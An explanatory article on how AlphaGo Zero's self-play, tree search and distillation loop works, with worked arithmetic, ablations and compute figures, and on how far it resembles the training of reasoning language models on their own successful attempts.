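# AlphaGo Zero's Self-Play Loop as a Precedent for Language Models That Train on Their Own Reasoning

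## AlphaGo Zero and the comparison with language models

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go, announced by the AI company DeepMind in October 2017. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reported that the program started from random moves and studied no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated one of the world's best players.

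AlphaGo Zero's training method has since become a point of comparison for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers now train many of these models on their own successful work. The model works on a problem at length, or many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. AlphaGo Zero also improved by training on its own best play, and it surpassed every human player. Whether language models can improve in the same way depends on how closely the two procedures match.

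### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. A player captures stones by occupying all the points next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Nothing in the game is hidden or random, so a powerful enough computer could follow every line of play to its end and pick a winning one, but no computer comes close to being able to do this. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who has rebuilt AlphaGo as a private project, estimates that roughly 361 choices at each turn and up to 300 turns give something like 361³⁰⁰ lines of play. That figure overcounts, since different orders of play often lead to the same position, but the number of distinct positions is still enormous. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026),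 puts it at 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Chess is also too large to search exhaustively, but a chess program can look a few moves ahead and judge the position by the pieces left on the board, because losing a queen for nothing is nearly always bad. Go has no such simple measure. A stone that looks pointless when played may decide the game much later, as happened with AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. MIT Technology Review's *AlphaGo Zero Shows Machines Can Become Superhuman Without Any Help* (2017) explained that the best players choose many of their moves by instinct, which is hard to turn into code.

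A Go program therefore needs a way to ignore most legal moves and a way to judge a position long before the game ends. A *policy* does the first by assigning a probability to each move, and a *value* does the second by estimating how likely the current position is to end in a win. The program also needs a procedure that uses both to look ahead, usually *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Before AlphaGo, programs that combined MCTS with hand-written Go expertise had reached strong amateur level. DeepMind's advance was to get the policy and the value from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts.

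### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero

The early versions of AlphaGo relied heavily on human knowledge. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had a policy network that learned first to predict the moves of human experts and then to win games against itself. A separate value network learned to predict who would win. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, also started from human expert moves, but its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training still began with human games and it still received hand-designed board features.

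AlphaGo Zero used no human games or handcrafted input features. It saw only the stones on the board and their recent history, and a single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The claim that it learned without human knowledge needs a small qualification, which "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" itself supplies. DeepMind gave the program the complete rules, including the legal moves in every position and an exact scoring method. The engineers also designed the network for a grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. The program started with no knowledge of how to play well.

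AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating one cycle. Given a position, the network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A tree search starts from those proposals, runs 1,600 simulated lines of play and usually selects a much stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays a whole game against itself, searching before every move, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that, for each position in those games, its proposals better match the search's results and its prediction better matches the actual winner. The improved network goes back into the search, which then starts from better proposals and finds even stronger moves.

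After 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, DeepMind matched AlphaGo Zero against the exact version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two hours of thinking time as in that match. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of them across many machines. A larger network trained for about 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman is indirect because all these opponents were programs, but those programs had decisively beaten the best professionals.

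### Language models, reasoning and distillation

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". It writes by choosing one token (a word or a piece of a word), adding it to the text and predicting again. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing from the internet, which produces a policy that imitates people. *Planning in LLMs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares this with the training of AlphaGo's first networks, which learned probabilities over the next move from expert games and so also imitated people.

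A system can learn a policy by imitation or by *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Suppose a language model writes twenty solutions to a programming exercise, and a test program finds that three work. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those three. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) because an automatic check determines the reward.

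Much of this training now goes into *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working at length, in what is called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a plain language model may answer at once and get it wrong. A reasoning model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to reach 408. The extra working takes time and computing power but tends to produce a better answer. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues count AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, among the methods that suggest treating such reasoning as a guided search.

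*Amplification* means getting a better answer from a model than it gives immediately. One way is to let the model reason for longer. Another is to ask it the same question fifty times and keep the most common answer, which helps as long as the wrong answers mostly differ from one another. AlphaGo Zero uses tree search for amplification.

*Distillation* does the reverse by training a model to give directly what a slower or stronger process produced. The model that needed three lines of working for 17 × 24 may come to answer without them after training on many thousands of such products and their answers. AlphaGo Zero's network does the same when it learns to propose immediately the move that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find.

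The slower process can be a different model, or even a different kind of system. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained search programs on board games, turned the search records into written reasoning, and trained language models on the text. One small model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, though none of the training text was about mathematics. Its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. The size of the gain depended on the model.

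That experiment used one round of distillation, with fixed teachers. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, the student becomes part of the next teacher. Researchers call this repeated version *expert iteration*. An expert (the search) finds good decisions in particular positions, an apprentice (the network) generalises them to positions the expert never examined, and the expert then searches again, guided by the better apprentice.

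### What the comparison claims

The claim is that training a reasoning model is, at least roughly, expert iteration on language. Its parts line up as follows.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random play | Imitation of human text |
| Policy | Probabilities over moves | Probabilities over tokens |
| Amplification | Tree search before every move | Long reasoning traces, or many attempts at one problem |
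| Outcome signal | The winner under the rules | A test, a known answer or a judging model |
| What training reinforces | The search's preferences at each move | Whole attempts that succeeded |

A reasoning model's starting point looks more like AlphaGo Master's than AlphaGo Zero's, because Master also learned from human examples before improving on its own output. The comparison still holds, since Master also became stronger than any human, but AlphaGo Zero's most celebrated feature, its lack of human data, is the one that applies least to language models.

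A more fundamental difference is what training reinforces. AlphaGo Zero's search supplies a corrected target for every move, even in games the program lost. A reasoning model is usually trained on one score for an entire answer, which may run to more than 100,000 tokens, and that score doesn't separate the step that solved the problem from the padding around it. According to Jang, the search improves the label on each move rather than determining which moves deserve credit for a win. He thinks tree search over language might still make a comeback, but nobody has yet shown that it works there as it does in Go.

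Critics of the comparison usually point out that Go has a perfect simulator, an outcome signal that is certain and easy to compute, and a bounded domain.

A *simulator* is a program that computes exactly what follows from any action. For Go, the rules are the simulator, so when AlphaGo Zero's search looks twenty moves ahead, it examines exactly the position those moves would produce. A commenter under *Planning in LLMs* attributes AlphaZero's improvement to this exact simulation. Go consists entirely of its tree of possible games, so a program can in theory become arbitrarily good by using more computing power to search that tree. A language model that plans a business negotiation can write out the other side's likely replies, but those replies are its own guesses, and further thought will not correct a mistaken belief about the other side. In the commenter's analysis, a model that trains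 on its own longer thinking gains no new data about the world and only learns to reach more quickly the conclusions it could already work out.

The *outcome signal* is the result that marks an attempt as a success or a failure. A Go game ends in a win or a loss, and a few lines of code can determine which. Human players finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead, but a computer cannot rely on such an agreement, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero under scoring rules that require no judgement. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests have a signal nearly as clear, but legal advice and summaries of novels do not. Even a clear signal is incomplete because, as Molfetta and colleagues observe, a final answer shows whether a solution worked but not how the solver rejected tempting alternatives along the way.

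Go is also a *bounded domain*. The board never grows, the rules never change, and AlphaGo Zero's training games lasted at most 722 moves. Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both see everything. Language has no such limits. MCTS also relies on counting how often it has tried each move, which is a problem in language because a model, as Jang notes, will most likely never produce the same step of reasoning twice.

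Each of the three objections applies more to some language model tasks than to others. Formal mathematics, where a program checks each step of a proof, has much in common with Go, and Hassabis describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving formal statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The comparison is strongest for formal mathematics and weaker for tasks that have no checker.

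People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models, use some of the techniques of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but doesn't say which, and he expects AlphaGo's search and planning to be critical for artificial general intelligence. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo Zero, has left DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for his own company. According to *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, he thinks models that must first be trained on vast amounts of text are the wrong approach, and wants a system that discovers knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did. Another commenter under *Planning in LLMs* doubted that language models could follow AlphaZero's example, because the gains from training them on their own output had so far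 stopped after two or three rounds. The discussion dates from the first rumours about OpenAI's Q* project, before reasoning models reached the public, so the commenter's evidence is old.

The dispute extends to the speed of AI progress. Some see AlphaGo Zero's three days of training as a preview of how fast AI could improve, while others see them as a peculiarity of board games. Both views rest on an assumption about how much of the Go self-play loop a reasoning model's training reproduces, which one can examine directly.

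## How one training cycle of AlphaGo Zero works

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search, self-play and training precisely enough that a reader can carry out a small version by hand.

### The network and the search

The network takes a position s and returns (p, v). The list p holds a probability for each of 362 moves, which are the 361 intersections and a pass. The number v runs from −1 to 1 and estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. The position enters the network as 17 grids the size of the board. Sixteen mark where each player's stones stood in the latest eight positions, and one marks the colour to play. The network needs the history because Go forbids certain repetitions, which it can't detect from the current stones alone.

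Each of the 1,600 *simulations* before a move is one walk down the search tree, starting from the position on the board. For every move a from a position s, the tree keeps three main numbers. The *prior* P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to the move. The *visit count* N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have passed through it, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that those simulations reached. At each position the walk follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

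U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves b from s, and c is a constant that the engineers tuned. Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. U is high for moves that have a high prior from the network and that the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move increases the denominator of its U and so lowers U, while visits to other moves slowly raise it. The search therefore eventually tries a neglected move, unless its prior is tiny. After many visits, U is small for every well-explored move, and the choice among them depends mostly on Q.

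The walk ends at a *leaf*, a position in the tree the program has not yet evaluated. The program runs the network on the leaf once, stores the resulting p as the priors of the moves from there, and carries v back up the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the new average. The sign of v flips from one level to the next because what is good for one player is bad for the other. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee also played fast games from the leaf to the end to estimate the leaf's value. AlphaGo Zero uses only v, except when a walk reaches the end of the game and the program scores the final position by the rules.

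After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts at the top of the tree into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

Here τ is a *temperature*. At τ = 1, a move that received half of the visits gets a probability of one half. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1.

### A search with three moves

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that every leaf the search reaches through A has a value of 0.1 for the player choosing the move, every leaf through B 0.5, and every leaf through C −0.2. In a real search the leaf values vary as the simulations go deeper, but constant values keep the arithmetic short. Let c be 1 and let Q be 0 for unvisited moves. Before the first simulation all three scores are 0, so the search picks A, the move with the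 highest prior.

| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move tried | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.760 | 0.173 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.224 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.245 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
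| 8 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.265 | B | 2, 6, 0 |

The search starts with A, the move the network rates most likely, and gets a mediocre result in each of the first two simulations. By the third, A's bonus has fallen enough for the search to try B, which turns out to be much better. The search then chooses B through the eighth and final simulation, but a ninth would return to A. If the search continued, it would not visit C until the 33rd simulation.

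The counts of 2, 6 and 0 give π = (0.25, 0.75, 0) at a temperature of 1. Sampling moves from the network's original probabilities would give an average value of 0.19 here, while sampling from π would give 0.40. The best possible average is 0.5, from always playing B, so eight simulations have achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement.

The prior keeps the search from putting all its visits on B. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem, which is to find the probabilities that maximise the average Q minus a penalty for departing from the network's p. The weight on the penalty falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a short search stays close to p and a long one follows the measured values. In the three-move example,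 the exact solution after eight simulations gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.30, 0.67 and 0.03. These are close to the visit counts, except that C received no visits.

### From games to training data

In self-play the program searches for both sides. During the first 30 moves of each game it sets τ = 1 and draws its move at random from π, which produces a variety of openings. After that it plays the most visited move. Each search reuses the part of the previous tree below the chosen move. The program resigns games that look clearly lost to save computation. The engineers disabled resignation in 10% of games and used the results to keep wrongly resigned games below 5%.

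The program also adds noise to the priors at the top of the tree. It replaces each prior with three quarters of the network's probability plus one quarter of a random number from a distribution that puts most of its weight on a few randomly chosen moves. The search can therefore occasionally explore any legal move seriously, and can still reject it if the results are bad.

For every position in a finished game, the program stores a triple (s, π, z) of the position, the search result and the outcome. The outcome z is +1 if the player to move at s won and −1 if that player lost. A 200-move game yields 200 different search results but only one outcome. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this shortage of independent outcomes can slow value training, and with it the search's ability to produce better policies.

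One iteration of self-play produces 25,000 games. Training samples positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games, or about twenty iterations' worth. This provides a large and varied supply of positions, but some of the games come from weaker versions of the player.

### What the loss does to the network

Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the following loss, averaged over batches of 2,048 positions:

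l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If a position leads to wins in some games and losses in others, the v that minimises this term is the average result. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The last term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising individual games. Its coefficient c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the search formula.

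In the three-move example, the policy term starts at −(0.25 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.3), or about 1.03. Its minimum is 0.56, which it reaches when p equals π. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the loss pushes each score by π − p, which is −0.35 for A, +0.45 for B and −0.10 for C. If one training step moved the scores by exactly these amounts, the probabilities would go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.43, 0.48 and 0.09. B would become the most likely move, the policy term would fall to 0.76, and the average value of the move the network chooses without search would rise from 0.19 to 0.26.

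Real steps are much smaller. They also change parameters that the network uses in every other position, so what it learns from one search can carry over to the rest of the game.

After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero tested the latest network against the best one so far in 400 games, with both using a full search. The new network took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. This margin guards against luck, since a new network of exactly equal strength would pass the test about 2% of the time.

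AlphaZero dropped the test. It keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest parameters. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero differed in other ways too, so this result does not isolate the effect of the test, but it shows that a strong player can emerge without it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the same program, mentions that AlphaZero kept the exploration noise and adjusted it to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

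### Why this is policy iteration

*Policy iteration* is a classic method for finding good decisions by alternating two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position, for example by playing it many times and recording the results. Policy improvement uses those estimates to choose better moves, which gives a new policy to evaluate.

AlphaGo Zero performs both steps approximately. The search is the improvement step, because it turns p into the stronger π. The self-play games are the evaluation step, because their results show how often a player using π wins from each position. Training then updates the network to match both π and the game results. As a result, v estimates the outcome of a game between two players who both search, rather than two players using the raw network. The search therefore evaluates its leaves by how the game would turn out between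 players much stronger than the raw network that proposes the moves.

According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), AlphaZero's tree search performs several improvement steps at once. The textbook method performs one, looking one move ahead and taking the best option. One round of tree search can therefore find a sequence of moves that pays off only at its end, which a one-move lookahead would miss until the value estimates for earlier positions reflected that payoff.

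The loop stops improving at a *fixed point*, where the search returns what the network already proposes and v matches the average result. The small example gets there quickly. If the network learns the target of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 exactly, a second search of eight simulations tries B in all eight and returns 0, 1 and 0. Once the network learns that, a third search changes nothing. In Go the process takes far longer because the leaf values also change. As the network gets better at endgames, its estimates of the positions before them change, and the best moves in those positions may change too.

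For a game such as Go, the ideal fixed point is perfect play by both sides, a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own moves. Some theoretical results suggest that similar loops reach this equilibrium. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) gives sufficient conditions for a cycle of exploration, improvement and supervised learning to converge to the equilibrium values. The conditions hold for a version that explores by random sampling, improves by MCTS and estimates values from the nearest recorded positions. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) proves that a related algorithm converges exponentially fast if each round looks far enough ahead. The simplest form of policy iteration has no such general guarantee in two-player games. Neither result covers AlphaGo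 Zero, whose neural network can generalise wrongly in ways that a nearest-neighbour rule or an exact table cannot.

A loop can also settle at a fixed point that is far from perfect play. Suppose C is the winning move and the network's value of −0.2 for it is wrong. After two rounds the network's probability for C is close to zero, so U for C is also close to zero and no simulation visits it. The program therefore never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

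The exploration noise exists for such cases. If the noise put its whole quarter share on C, the priors would become 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the tenth simulation would go to C. In a search of 1,600 simulations, C would then get enough visits for the search to examine what follows it. Whether the search recognises a good move once it reaches one depends on v. *Targeted Search Control* states that search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough for the current policy.

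Any loop of this kind, in Go or elsewhere, works only if the amplified process finds something the network does not already do and the learner receives a signal that it is better.

### How much the search adds

The difference in playing strength between the network with search and the network alone measures how much the amplification step adds. After the 40-day training run, Silver and colleagues entered both in a tournament at five seconds a move. The raw network, which played its most probable move without searching, reached an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program reached 5,185.

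The network with search is rated 2,130 Elo points above the raw network. By the usual Elo formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Nobody can check this figure directly. The rating difference comes from games against a chain of opponents of intermediate strength.

Distillation had still made the raw network strong. Using a single evaluation per move, it was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, whose search ran on 176 graphics processors.

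The search probably had a smaller advantage over the network during training than the 2,130-point gap suggests. In self-play the program spent about 0.4 seconds per move on 1,600 simulations, while the tournament allowed five seconds, enough for roughly 20,000 simulations at the same pace. The search that supplied the training targets was therefore weaker than the one used in the tournament. The gap also doesn't show how much more the loop could have improved the program, because the search may still have been finding things the network could learn, or a network of this size may have been unable to store what the search works out for each move.

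AlphaGo Zero learned late in training to understand *ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. This suggests a limit of the network, because a player has to follow a ladder stone by stone, which suits a search better than a single evaluation by the network.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a similar pattern for AlphaZero in the games it studied. AlphaZero performed optimally with search, but considerably worse when it drew moves directly from its policy network. The study concluded that AlphaZero had not learned an optimal policy, only one good enough for the search to build on. It also found positions where the network's policy output chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss.

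### When search fails to improve the policy

The cycle assumes that the search's move probabilities, π, are better than the network's own, p. This is usually true with 1,600 simulations and at most 362 possible moves, but the assumption fails when the search runs few simulations.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which search makes the player worse. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Playing from those probabilities yields 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves and picks the better one yields 0, because both moves are worth 0.

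The visit counts cause further problems as training targets. In the earlier example, the target for C was 0 although no simulation had visited it, so training lowers C's probability without evidence. Grill and colleagues add that after the search finds a strong new line, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. Counts from a short search are also crude, because eight simulations can only produce probabilities in steps of one eighth.

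Exploration noise does not fix this. It spreads the search over more moves, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that adding noise to an already optimal policy can make it worse.

Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this by changing how the search picks candidates at the top of the tree. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability and examines the moves with the highest totals. The move with the highest total is exactly a random draw from the network's policy. After the simulations, the program adds to each total an amount that grows with the move's measured value, then plays the move with the highest new total. This can replace the original draw only with a move whose measured value is at least as high, so if the measurements are correct, the result can't be worse than the policy on average.

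In the three-move case with two simulations, the good move is among the two candidates about 49% of the time. A player that relies entirely on the measured values would average about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the network alone and 0 for the naive search. For the training targets, Gumbel AlphaZero gives each unvisited move an estimated average value, so that training does not lower a move's probability just because the search did not visit it.

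The experiments used MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game instead of receiving the rules. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full 19×19 board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero, so the original method was already adequate with a large budget. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses the Gumbel version because it learns with few simulations, and notes its stronger play early in training. Ordinary MuZero's failure is relevant beyond board games because developers also face small budgets when each attempt takes a lot of compute.

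### What the ablations show

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Silver and colleagues ran two ablations that help explain AlphaGo Zero's strength.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it correctly predicted 54.3% of moves, against 49.0% for the network that had taught itself for three days and 51.3% for a larger one that had done so for 40 days. The self-taught player still defeated the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a different kind of strategy from the one humans use.

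The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of the professional games. According to a sentence in the main text, the human-trained network did, but the table of errors lists a lower error for the self-taught network, 0.177 against 0.207. The table fits the rest of the account better, since a player can judge a position well without choosing the moves a person would choose.

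The experiment compares imitation with self-play. It shows that human data was unnecessary and that copying human moves was a poor stopping point. It does not settle whether a program that starts with human games and then improves by self-play ends up weaker than one trained by self-play alone. AlphaGo Master's heavy defeat doesn't settle this either, because Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in more than its human start.

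The other ablation tested the network design. AlphaGo Lee used two separate networks of plain *convolutional* layers, which scan the board for local patterns. AlphaGo Zero used one joint network of *residual* blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, making very deep networks easier to train. Silver and colleagues trained all four combinations of separate or joint networks and convolutional or residual layers on the same two million self-play games, and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search.

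Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at estimating value. It also needed less computation, which allowed more simulations in the same time. Silver and colleagues think this efficiency explains part of the gain, but that the main benefit came from using one internal representation for both policy and value.

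These effects are large, since a 600-point advantage corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Together they nearly equal the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero in the final tournament. The effects and the gap come from different experiments with networks of different sizes, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But they suggest that a good part of AlphaGo Zero's progress over its predecessor came from a better network, which the loop needed to learn from the search results.

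### Expert iteration, the parallel discovery

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed this loop independently of DeepMind at University College London and named it expert iteration. Their first version, which had a policy network but no value network, appeared after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper was published.

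"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" bases the idea of training a network on the results of tree search on a theory in psychology that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. According to the paper, a person who studies a game deeply develops better intuitions, which make further study more productive. The tree search corresponds to slow thinking and the network to fast thinking.

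*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* reports experiments on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board of hexagons with a chain of stones. The experiments used a 9×9 board and 10,000 simulations per search. In each round, the network played games against itself, and the search analysed one position from each game. A new network was then trained on these analyses and guided the next search.

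"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search", which applied a similar cycle to the game of Hex, compared two training targets that the AlphaGo Zero paper did not compare: the single move that the search chose and the full distribution of its visits. The networks were almost equally good at predicting the search's choice, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on the visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. When the search finds two moves about equally strong, the visit counts show that the choice between them hardly matters, so the network can use its capacity on positions where the choice does matter.

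A search guided by a good network won 97% of its games against a plain search with the same number of simulations. Doubling the simulations of the plain search produced a win rate of only 56%. The network's evaluations made the search about twice as slow, but the better guidance far outweighed the lost speed. Over a longer run, the networks learned to judge quickly what had once required a slow search, and later networks playing without any search comfortably beat the complete search players from earlier in training.

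Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, which plays without search and makes the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. REINFORCE is the closer of the two to RLVR, which also reinforces whole attempts. Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily from round to round. They attribute this to the search, which considers many possible replies, so its recommendations don't merely exploit the current opponent's weaknesses. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion full of hand-written Hex knowledge, in 75.3% of games at equal numbers of simulations. A stronger version of MoHex existed but was not available for the comparison.

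They named two quantities that control how fast such a loop learns. The first is the gap between the network and the search it guides, which limits how much the next network can gain. The second is how closely the next network matches that search. The network gains little if it can't learn from the search, and nothing if the search only returns the network's own predictions.

Their program also ran without some of AlphaGo Zero's safeguards. They did not test each new network before it took over, because testing would have taken too much computation and they did not find it necessary. They also added no random noise to the priors, since their search formula already tried every move at the top of the tree at least once. By their estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times more computation in training than they did, yet the same basic loop worked for both teams, in two different games.

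## How fast the programs improved and how much computing it took

It is hard to judge AlphaGo Zero's speed from its three days of training alone, because many chips working in parallel can do in three days what would take one chip years.

### AlphaGo Zero's two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. The first run, which lasted three days, used a network of 20 residual blocks and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Silver and colleagues found this surprising, because AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After three hours the program was still focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. At 19 hours its play took account of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. At 70 hours it played a game that involved several battles at once and ended in a half-point win.

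The second run used 40 blocks, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games, six times as many as the first. The final program's Elo rating of 5,185 was 327 points above AlphaGo Master's 4,858, while AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739. A 327-point gap predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, close to the program's 89–11 win over Master. DeepMind tied the scale to the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because ratings based only on games between versions of one program are unrealistically high.

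In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that each iteration made the system slightly stronger. At 25,000 games per iteration, the three-day run had about 196 iterations, or one every 22 minutes.

The gains were much larger early in training. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, the longer run passed Master's level after 21 days. The article wrongly gives the score of the match against Master as 100–0, so its date may be wrong too. If the date is right, the program gained about 330 Elo points in the last 19 days. In the shorter run, it gained more than 1,800 points in the first 36 hours, counting only its climb from the level of Crazy Stone, an older Go program rated at about 1,900. Assuming each run produced games at a steady rate, the program gained at least 750 points per million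 games at the start of the shorter run and about 24 per million at the end of the longer one.

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating rises steeply and then flattens when plotted against hours of training, but the curve looks much straighter when plotted against doublings of training time. Going from 36 hours to 21 days, nearly four doublings, added about 1,120 points, and going from 21 to 40 days, nearly one doubling, added about 330. Both work out to roughly 300 to 350 points per doubling. The comparison is rough because it joins two runs with different networks and mixes ratings taken at different thinking times. It suggests that the program could still improve, but that each further gain of the same size took a multiple of the previous computation.

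### AlphaZero's hours and its hardware

AlphaZero reached its milestones within hours. DeepMind published two sets of figures, the first in a December 2017 preprint and the second in *Science* a year later.

| Game | Program overtaken | Time to overtake it, preprint | Time to overtake it, journal | Full training run, preprint | Full training run, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
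| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 30 hours | 34 hours | 13 days |

The preprint and journal figures agree for chess and shogi but differ by a factor of almost four for Go. The preprint gives eight hours and the journal gives 30, which is the better figure to cite because it replaced the earlier one. The first Go run passed AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 training steps and the second after 74,000, so the second learned more from each step but took about nine times as long to generate games for each one.

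Both runs used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's specialised AI chips, for self-play. In the journal article, Silver and colleagues estimate that one of these chips runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time. A single chip would need more than two years to do the self-play from the four hours of chess training, 17 years for the 30 hours of Go, and 178 years for the full 13 days. Training the network took far fewer chips, 16 second-generation TPUs according to the journal article and 64 according to the preprint.

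In the journal's matches, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. Separate training runs reached similar strength, so the fast learning was not due to one lucky run.

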